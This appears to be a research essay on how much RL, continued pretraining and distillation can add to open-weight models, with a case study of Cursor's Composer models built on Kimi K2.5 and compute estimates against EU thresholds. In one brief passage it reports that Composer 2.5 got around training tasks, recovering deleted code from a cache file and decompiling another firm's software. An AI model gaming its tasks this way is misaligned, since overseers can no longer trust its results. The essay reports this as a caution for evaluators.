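In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers to make a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts, the trained models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six.

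The researchers also removed from the training set every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of that form. The base model could write such expressions, but hardly ever did so for a puzzle that needed one, even with far more attempts than it would get during training. Through RL on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these expressions correctly.

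Some combinations remained hard. In an expression such as A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to a division before it has worked out the divisor. On four-number puzzles, the smallest model's solutions of this form were right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for solutions that divided one pair of numbers by another.

RL can also help models that use tools. Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might learn more if they could act, see the result and act again. Zhai and Shao (2026) tested such models in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* On tasks where the model had to find one piece of information before it could look for the next, the RL-trained model's lead over the base model grew as both got more attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, and Zhai and Shao saw that same pattern on simpler tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data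 reduced the range of the multi-step tasks that the model could solve.

In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, the model already had the elementary skills, and RL taught it to combine them. That is still a new ability in any practical sense, because a model that has each skill may still fail at tasks that require using several together.

Other studies found that RL failed at this. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often raising accuracy on each above 69%. In almost all cases, the models still couldn't solve problems that needed two of the skills together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. But the training included no combined problems, so it never rewarded the models for combining skills. Yuan and colleagues' model failed in the same way after practising only single functions.

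*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. It found that RL extended a model's ability to solve chains of small algebra problems, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those, RL did not help, even though the model could already solve every part. The difference may be due to the practice problems, since Yuan and colleagues used combinations of two, while *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts. A model that had not been trained on even two-part chains may have solved so few of these that RL had little to reinforce.

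### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both results in their small models. On problems with 2 to 10 calculations, which pretraining had covered, RL improved the score on a single attempt but left pass@128 unchanged. When they used RL on problems with 11 to 14 calculations, which the model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on those problems and harder ones. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard produced no such gain. The researchers counted an answer as right only if every step was right, so lucky answers don't explain the improvement.

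Yue and colleagues tested models on school mathematics, competition problems and programming, all of which are common in pretraining data. When a base model can already solve most of the problems within 128 attempts, few are left to test whether RL adds new abilities. Their result is good evidence about RL on familiar subjects, but we can't conclude much from it about the limits of RL in general.

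Training length also matters, though its effect depends on the task. The best-known work on long runs is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to Nguyen and colleagues, ProRL found that prolonged RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve in areas where the base model did badly. Zhang and colleagues also cite ProRL's gains on artificial reasoning tasks that were difficult for the base models.

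On familiar mathematics, longer training can instead reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-attempt score on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

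Their explanation follows from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, which is already almost 100%, but it can make the model favour one line of reasoning and abandon others that it would need for other problems. Since most RL updates come from problems of this kind, overall pass@256 tends to fall even if the model is also learning something new.

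Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed all 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. Chance accounts for part of these changes, since a model can fail a problem 256 times in a row even if its success rate is above zero.

In another, more persuasive experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. GRPO would have learned nothing from such groups, but this experiment scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0. Training could then make the failed answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had seldom tried. So RL can learn a little from failure alone, although a failed attempt doesn't show which answer is right.

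When a model's average pass@k score is compared before and after further training, the problems it lost cancel out the ones it gained. This is a sensible way to judge a training method, but certifiers of open-weight models need to know the gains separately, because a modifier who trains a derivative still has the base model and can use whichever works better for each task. If the derivative gains ten dangerous abilities and loses twenty harmless ones, its average falls, but the modifier can do ten dangerous things that were impossible before.

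### Forgetting and gains that do not transfer

Nguyen and colleagues measured gains and losses separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy problems, hard problems, or a whole set of mathematics problems, for 512 steps each time. They then gave each trained version 128 attempts at each problem in three tests.

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
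| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Whole set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems worked best, but it beat the base model by about a point or less, which could easily be noise. The results were clearer when the researchers extended that run to 2,048 steps. The model kept getting better at problems the base model had never solved, but its overall pass@128 fell because it was forgetting how to solve easier ones. Someone modifying a model for only one task may accept that loss.

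Xu and colleagues tested how well gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. They joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next, and trained Qwen3 models on the joined problems. They compared these models with models that had received RL on ordinary mathematics problems, testing both on mathematics and on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of questions that cover science and many other subjects. The gains below are in percentage points over ordinary RL, not over the base model.

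| Model size (parameters) | Gain in mathematics | Gain on GPQA and MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 30 billion | 14.3 | 2.9 |

Some of the improvement carried over, but for all except the smallest model, it was much smaller than the improvement in mathematics. On GPQA alone, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary RL. The large gain for the biggest model calls for some caution, because its ordinary RL version scored worse in mathematics than the 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that something went wrong with the comparison run.

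Better-chosen training data can extend the gains to more skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. Xu and colleagues found that problems combining physics and mathematics worked better than simply mixing problems from the two subjects. Anyone modifying a model to make it broadly better therefore needs compute and suitable multi-step problems with answers that software can check.

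### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments shows RL teaching a model an elementary skill it lacked altogether. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this, and in their experiments RL failed until pretraining had included some basic examples. The experiments do show that RL can turn elementary skills into longer procedures that the base model almost never managed.

| Method | Gain that researchers have demonstrated | Largest model |
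|---|---|---|
| RL on familiar mathematics and programming | More reliable answers to problems that the base model could sometimes solve, with few new ones | 32 billion parameters (Yue and colleagues) |
| RL on combined tasks just beyond the model's reach | Longer or unfamiliar combinations of skills that the model already had | 8 billion parameters (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Continued pretraining followed by RL | Harder reasoning problems than RL alone could reach | 100 million parameters (Zhang and colleagues) |

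The cleanest experiments used the smallest models, because researchers could control or inspect everything a model had learned only at that size. Zhang and colleagues' models were about a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b. A larger base model will usually know more elementary skills, which gives RL more to combine, but it may also have combined many of them already, especially if its developer trained it with RL for a long time. Academic experiments on such small models can't show which effect is stronger. Companies have trained much larger models, and Nguyen and colleagues cite one of them, the coding model Composer 2, as evidence that RL can produce new strategies.

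## What happened when a company spent more on training than the open model's makers had?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has done further training on a much larger scale than the academic experiments. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it into two programming models, Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026). Cursor says it used several times as much compute on them as Moonshot had used on K2.5.

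### How Cursor trained the model

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose a base model from three open-weight candidates, K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor's researchers tested what each model knew about programming libraries, how well it could reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. They deliberately ignored tests of how well the models worked as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change that drastically. If they are right, a certifier who tests an open model as an agent learns little about how its derivatives will perform.

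In the first stage, Cursor continued pretraining the model on a large dataset, most of it code. It spent most of this stage's compute on passages of up to 32,000 tokens. It then trained the model for a shorter phase on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, followed by a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The model became steadily better at predicting Cursor's private code.

To test whether this stage helped the later RL, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same RL run. Copies that predicted the private code better before RL earned more reward during it. Three copies is a small sample, but the result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in their much smaller models.

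In the RL stage, Cursor gave the model programming tasks in sessions that closely imitated real Cursor sessions, with the same tools the finished product would have. It rewarded correct code, concise code and good engineering practice. It never used the same task twice, and it chose harder tasks more often as training went on. It also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

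Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's existing tests. Cursor also added more precise feedback. When the model made a mistake during a long task, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, the researchers inserted a hint at that point and trained the model to respond without the hint as it did with it.

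### Scores before and after

Cursor published results on three tests. It built the first, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported problems in public software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can carry out tasks through a computer's command line. A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, so the table includes both Cursor's scores for K2.5 and Moonshot's published scores.

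| Model | CursorBench-3 | CursorBench v3.1 (harder) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | 36.0% | – | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | – | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 52.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2% | 79.8% | 69.3% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat K2.5 by 8.6 percentage points in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points using Moonshot's figure for K2.5. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from Composer 2's familiarity with Cursor's tools. GLM-5 also scored 6.4 points lower in Cursor's harness than in its developer's own test. A short round of fine-tuning might have closed much of this gap without teaching the models anything about programming.

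The Terminal-Bench results are harder to attribute to the harness, since Composer 2 led by 10.9 points even using Moonshot's figure. Composer 2.5 extended that lead to 18.5 points and led by 6.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

CursorBench shows the largest improvement. K2.5 came last of the ten models in Cursor's comparison, and Composer 2 came second, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Cursor designed both the test and the training tasks to resemble its customers' work, so Composer 2 had relevant training that its rivals lacked. In the test's favour, the tasks come from private sessions, so the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data. The median task also requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests.

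*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside company that tests AI models, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a set of difficult software problems. Cursor's training evidently produced a much better programming model than K2.5, even if the improvement is smaller than Cursor's own test indicates.

### Did the RL add new abilities?

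Yue and colleagues found that RL improved a model's average score but reduced the range of problems it could solve with many attempts. In Cursor's RL stage, by contrast, both the average score and best-of-K rose throughout the training. Best-of-K takes the best result from K attempts at each task, so it resembles pass@k. Cursor's researchers conclude that RL was increasing the number of tasks the model could solve, as well as "reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths".

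But both scores can rise without any new ability unless K is large. If RL raises the success rate on a task from 2% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to almost 100%, even though the model could already solve the task occasionally before RL.

A more convincing test would be to give the model from just before the RL stage about a thousand attempts at each task, and then check whether the finished model could reliably solve the tasks the earlier one had never solved. The testers would need to show the earlier model a few examples in Cursor's harness first, so they didn't mistake unfamiliarity with the tools for a lack of ability. They would also need to read the successful solutions, because Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found ways around some of its training tasks, for example by recovering details of deleted code from a leftover cache file.

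The finding may well be right, though the published evidence doesn't establish it. Chen and colleagues saw the range of problems a model could solve shrink when they trained it on the same problems many times, and Cursor avoided that repetition. Cursor's tasks also require long sequences of actions with tools, and Zhai and Shao found that on some tasks of that kind, the RL-trained model's lead grew as both models got more attempts.

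A certifier of K2.5 could leave this question open, because they would want to know what continued pretraining and RL achieved together, and continued pretraining can add knowledge whether or not RL can. Cursor measured best-of-K only from the start of the RL stage, after continued pretraining on a large amount of extra code.

### How much compute did Cursor use?

After the release of Composer 2, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the model's total compute, according to *Cursor’s Composer 2 started from Kimi*. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, or about 5.7 times the compute of the base.

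Moonshot's token counts allow an estimate of these amounts in FLOP. Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). To make K2.5, it trained a version from near the end of that run on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). A final phase with longer passages used 500 billion tokens and then 200 billion. K2 and K2.5 both use only 32 billion of their parameters per token, so N in the formula 6ND is 32 billion.

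| Training run | Tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 pretraining | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| K2.5 joint training on text and images | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| K2.5 training on longer passages | 0.7 trillion | 0.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2.5 in total | 31.2 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

This estimate leaves out Moonshot's RL and some smaller items, such as training the part of the model that processes images. Together, the omitted items would have to add two-thirds to the estimate for K2.5 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. K2.5 was therefore probably below the threshold, but applying Cursor's shares to the estimate puts both derivatives above it.

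| Model | Base's share of compute | Cursor's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The training compute Cursor added exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP on its own in both cases. The EU treats a modifier as a provider when the added compute reaches one-third of the original model's, and even for Composer 2, Cursor added nine times that threshold.

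The shares come from Cursor's own statements, and reports of them differ. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) attributes a quarter of all the compute to the base, which matches Robinson's wording. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. If so, Cursor's continued pretraining alone would have taken three times the base's compute, or about 94 trillion tokens, before counting RL. That is hard to believe for data that is mostly code. Synopticon Research, citing a post by Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger, puts Cursor's contribution at four times the base's compute, which would make the total 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

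A chart that Cursor released with Composer 2.5 allows a partial check. According to AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, the chart shows 7.5% of the compute going to Kimi K2 and 7.5% to K2.5. The equal shares fit Moonshot's token counts and indicate that Cursor included both of Moonshot's training runs in the base.

It is less clear what Cursor counted as its own compute. It may have included the compute used to generate attempts during RL, which 6ND leaves out. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If Cursor trained on everything the model generated, generation would make up a quarter of the RL compute. Subtracting a quarter of all Cursor's compute for Composer 2 would still leave a total of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor also had a reason to emphasise its own work, since Robinson was answering critics who accused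 the company of hiding its use of K2.5. But Composer 2 would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP only if Cursor had overstated its own compute more than fourfold.

### Abilities outside programming

Cursor aimed all this training at programming. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes", according to The Decoder. Federico Cassano, who worked on the models at Cursor, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the hosting company Fireworks AI explained why in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model's weights can hold only so much, so using all of that capacity for software engineering makes the model better at it and cheaper to run.

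Cursor's published scores for the two models cover only software work, so they don't show how the training affected Composer's other abilities. Composer may have become worse at science or general knowledge, but narrow training can also have wider benefits. When Moonshot used RL to improve K2.5's work with images, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a text-only science test, rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. Running GPQA-Diamond on Composer would cost little.

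Moonshot's own progress from K2 to K2.5 gives some idea of what broader training can do. Moonshot roughly doubled the number of training tokens and also improved the post-training. K2.5 scored 87.6% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 84.5% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 31.5%, compared with 23.9%. Those gains are useful but moderate for so much extra compute, and the new post-training may account for part of them.

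Of the dangerous abilities a model can have, Cursor's training seems most likely to have improved hacking. K2.5 scored 41.3% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws in real software from a short description, compared with 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Composer 2.5 would probably do better than K2.5, because finding such flaws requires the same close reading of large programs that Cursor trained for. In another workaround Cursor describes, Composer 2.5 decompiled Java code (turned it back into something readable) to work out how another company's software functioned. Security researchers also decompile code, but K2.5 may already have been able to do this. Only a CyberGym score for Composer 2.5 in a comparable harness would show whether the risk increased.

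It would also be useful to compare Composer 2.5 with Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6. K2.6 came out in April 2026, according to Build Fast with AI (2026), but Cursor stayed with K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.5. If K2.6 is about as good at programming as Composer 2.5, Cursor's extra compute added little that Moonshot's next model didn't offer. If K2.6 is much weaker, the case that a derivative can outgrow its base becomes stronger. Cursor's results table for Composer 2.5 includes Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but not K2.6.

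### What kind of modifier is Cursor?

Cursor used more compute than Moonshot had, so its experience is consistent with the view that a large gain in capability takes a large amount of compute. The final scores don't show how much of the gain a run with less compute would have produced. The case shows that at least one third party could obtain that much compute and had a commercial reason to use it.

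Wallace and colleagues limited their tests of gpt-oss to a modifier who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, and Cursor is well outside that limit. It used enough compute on Composer 2 to have trained K2.5 three times over. It also had records of real programming sessions and systems that could run hundreds of thousands of test environments at once. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

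A regulator can find such a company more easily than an anonymous modifier, but may not recognise its model as a derivative. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning K2.5. Robinson confirmed the connection only after users had found references to Kimi. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said its access to K2.5 was part of an authorised commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model, which Cursor did.

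## How much compute would a third party need?

Cursor put about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP into Composer 2, which would cost roughly $25 million in rented computing time. Few modifiers have that much to spend, and how much capability a smaller budget can buy depends heavily on the method. For a few thousand dollars, training a model on a stronger model's answers can give it abilities that the stronger model's developer spent millions to create.

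### Measuring gains in units of compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be easier or harder to achieve than ten extra points in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is how many times more training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. They calculate it in four steps:

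1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would bring a model without the improvement up to p*.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′ / C.

An improvement with a CEG of 5 helps as much on that test as five times more training compute would.

The third step is the difficult one, because it requires knowing how well the ordinary model would have done with more training. Researchers can test this directly with small models. The experiments in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for example, used a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original size.

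Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments. When an improved model beat a larger ordinary one, they used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the increase in compute that would match the improvement. For example, prompting Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM to reason step by step improved its school mathematics more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so the prompting helped at least as much as multiplying training compute by about 9 (540/62).

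Elsewhere they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one mathematics study, a model with about 200 times more pretraining compute scored 72%, while the smaller model scored 52%. A better way of training the checker that picks among the model's answers added 8 points. That is 8/20 of the larger model's 20-point gain, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers. When Minerva also uses a majority vote among its answers, the straight-line method gives it a CEG of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a huge CEG may only mean that ordinary pretraining barely helps with a task.

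### Large gains from cheap training

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of how much people can add to a finished model. They covered five types of method: teaching the model to use tools, prompting it better, writing software that organises its work (scaffolding), choosing among several of its answers, and improving the data for fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises their finding that some methods match 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. The full results vary more. Most of the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) were above 5 and several were above 20, while the one-time costs ranged from nothing to about 10% of the cost of pretraining.

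The tool and data methods are generally the only ones that train the model itself. Prompting and scaffolding need no training, and choosing among answers usually involves training a second model to judge them.

| What the model learned from | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% |
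| Demonstrations of people using a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 in answering questions | 0.01% |
| Programming puzzles that it wrote and solved itself | More than 22 in programming | 0.04% |
| Explanations written by stronger models (Orca) | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | About 5 on easier science and mathematics tests; more than 67 on harder ones | 10% |

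The methods in the table that used the least compute each improved a fairly narrow set of skills. Orca and Minerva, which improved at more kinds of problem, used well over 1% of pretraining compute. More pretraining compute tends to help with nearly everything, so a CEG of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the pretraining compute.

These multipliers would probably be smaller for a model released today. Most of the models in the survey started with little or no post-training, whereas the developers of gpt-oss and K2.5 had already trained them to follow instructions, use tools and reason, so a modifier can't get those same gains again. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models. They didn't know how much several methods would achieve together, or whether the gains would grow or shrink with larger models.

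On the other hand, researchers found a large new source of improvement soon after the survey. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this kind of training improved results on hard science and mathematics tests as much as using about 10 times the compute would have, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The extra training probably used less than 20% more compute. The estimate involves some guesswork because OpenAI hasn't said exactly which model o1 started from. Roughly half of the gain came from longer reasoning at run time, and about one in ten of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Even so, a certifier who had tried every method known in 2023 would have missed a gain of this size.

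Forecasting the next such gain is even harder. Eli and Joel, who work on risk assessment for SaferAI, extended the 2023 survey to see how quickly these methods were improving. They concluded that there was too little data to tell, and called for experiments using tests of dangerous capabilities instead of general multipliers.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining compute still limits what later training can achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best post-trained models reached, then checked whether later models stayed within that limit. On four of six tests, the limits predicted later results to within 2%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising, which fits the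 work on reinforcement learning, a method that is most effective where software can check the answers. But the limits describe what developers have achieved with ordinary methods, and someone who trains a model as heavily as Cursor did could exceed them.

### What a training run costs

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, or 7.2 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4 million and take a thousand such chips about a month.

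Published estimates for large training runs give similar prices. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, or $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues cite about $50 million for GPT-4 and estimate that its training took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which works out to $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. Rental prices change quickly. At $4 an hour, every figure below would double.

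| Training | Size of the run | FLOP | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 long worked solutions | 32 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens per solution, five passes | 1 × 10¹⁹ | $13 |
| RL on 12,000 mathematics problems | 4 billion parameters, 80 answers per problem, 5,000 tokens per answer | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | $210 |
| Distillation (Orca, 2023) | 13 billion parameters, 6 million examples, four passes | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $2,600 |
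| Continued pretraining (Minerva, 2022) | 540 billion parameters, about a tenth of PaLM's original training | 2.5 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| Continued pretraining (Kimi K2 to K2.5, 2026) | 32 billion parameters in use per token, 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | $4.0 million |

The fine-tuning and RL rows are illustrative calculations with assumed token counts. They use a thousand examples, which some researchers have found enough to distil capable models, and 12,000 problems, the size of Xu and colleagues' training set. The other rows are estimates for real runs, though the K2.5 figure covers only the joint training on text and images. Moonshot developed both K2 and K2.5, but a third party starting from K2 would have needed as much compute for the same training.

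The cost of renting chips excludes staff, data, failed runs and earlier experiments, which together can cost far more than the training itself. Training the mathematics checker with the CEG of 8 took only about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people first had to mark 800,000 steps of reasoning as right or wrong. Even at five seconds per step, that is over 1,100 hours of work.

Wallace and colleagues allowed a modifier of gpt-oss a budget whose low end was $1 million. At these prices, that buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12% of the estimated pretraining compute for K2.5. All of that pretraining would cost about $8.3 million, so compute alone doesn't sharply separate modifiers from developers. A developer also needs data, experience and a team that can keep a large training run going, and these may be harder to get than the chips.

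Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that making a model better at most things would take an extra 14.4% of its original compute. They use a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they look for a fall of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance. That requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. For K2.5, the extra compute would be about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1.2 million.

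The figure corresponds to the smallest general improvement a researcher could reliably detect, and an improvement that small may make little practical difference. It also assumes more of the original kind of training, but more targeted training can achieve more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method, UL2R, that drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

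### Paying for attempts in reinforcement learning

The cost of an RL run includes writing the attempts, at two operations per parameter for each token, as well as training on them, at six. If a model with N parameters writes T tokens and trains on a share f of them, the run takes about

RL FLOP ≈ N × T × (2 + 6f)

The attempts account for a quarter of the compute when the model trains on everything it writes (f = 1), and more when the software skips problems the model can no longer learn from. About three-quarters of the problems fell into that category late in Xu and colleagues' run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Skipping them would reduce f to about a quarter and the total to 3.5NT, and the attempts would make up 57% of that total.

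The cost can rise further because chips work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a passage together, but a model has to generate an answer one token at a time. If chips generate text at a tenth of their training speed, the $210 RL run in the table costs about $690. Programming agents also need computers to run and test their code. Even with these costs, an individual could still afford RL on a small model.

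### Learning from a stronger model

The argument from compute assumes that whoever wants a new ability has to supply the compute to create it. With distillation, the teacher model's developer has already used that compute. The student model also avoids the main obstacle in RL, because the teacher supplies good solutions that the student might never have found by trial and error.

The clearest example in Davidson and colleagues' survey is Orca, which Microsoft researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a wide range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train (estimates run from 4 to 24 times). The fine-tuning used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4's training. The fine-tuning figure excludes the compute OpenAI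 used to develop the two models that wrote the explanations.

The savings vary. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 60% in one set of experiments and fiftyfold in another, and use roughly tenfold as a working figure.

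A student model can learn much more when the teacher's answers are checked first. In one experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, a small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it trained on unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when the researchers first ran the programs to verify them. A student may also learn its teacher's style without matching its ability on tasks missing from the training data. In research presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an open model trained on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap in ability between them.

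Companies may already be doing this on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies sought Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and using tools.

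Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and request data, and that other firms confirmed some of the findings. But Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. Its statement doesn't include the underlying records or any measure of how much the exchanges improved the other models.

Training on this much material would be cheap. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, training a model like K2.5 on all of them once would take about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.05% of K2.5's estimated pretraining compute. Renting the chips would cost around $4,500. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips. That claim is more plausible for the other use Anthropic describes, which is generating tens of thousands of tasks for RL.

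Access to a good teacher model may therefore limit a modifier more than compute does. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but Anthropic describes one resale network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If the teacher is itself an open-weight model, a modifier can run it privately and nobody can cut off access.

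Distillation is limited because a student model mostly approaches its teacher's level. Davidson and colleagues point out that it can't improve the strongest existing models, which have no stronger model to learn from. Related experiments with reinforcement-learning agents suggest that reusing an earlier model saves less compute when the goal is to surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite work in which reusing an earlier agent cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5.

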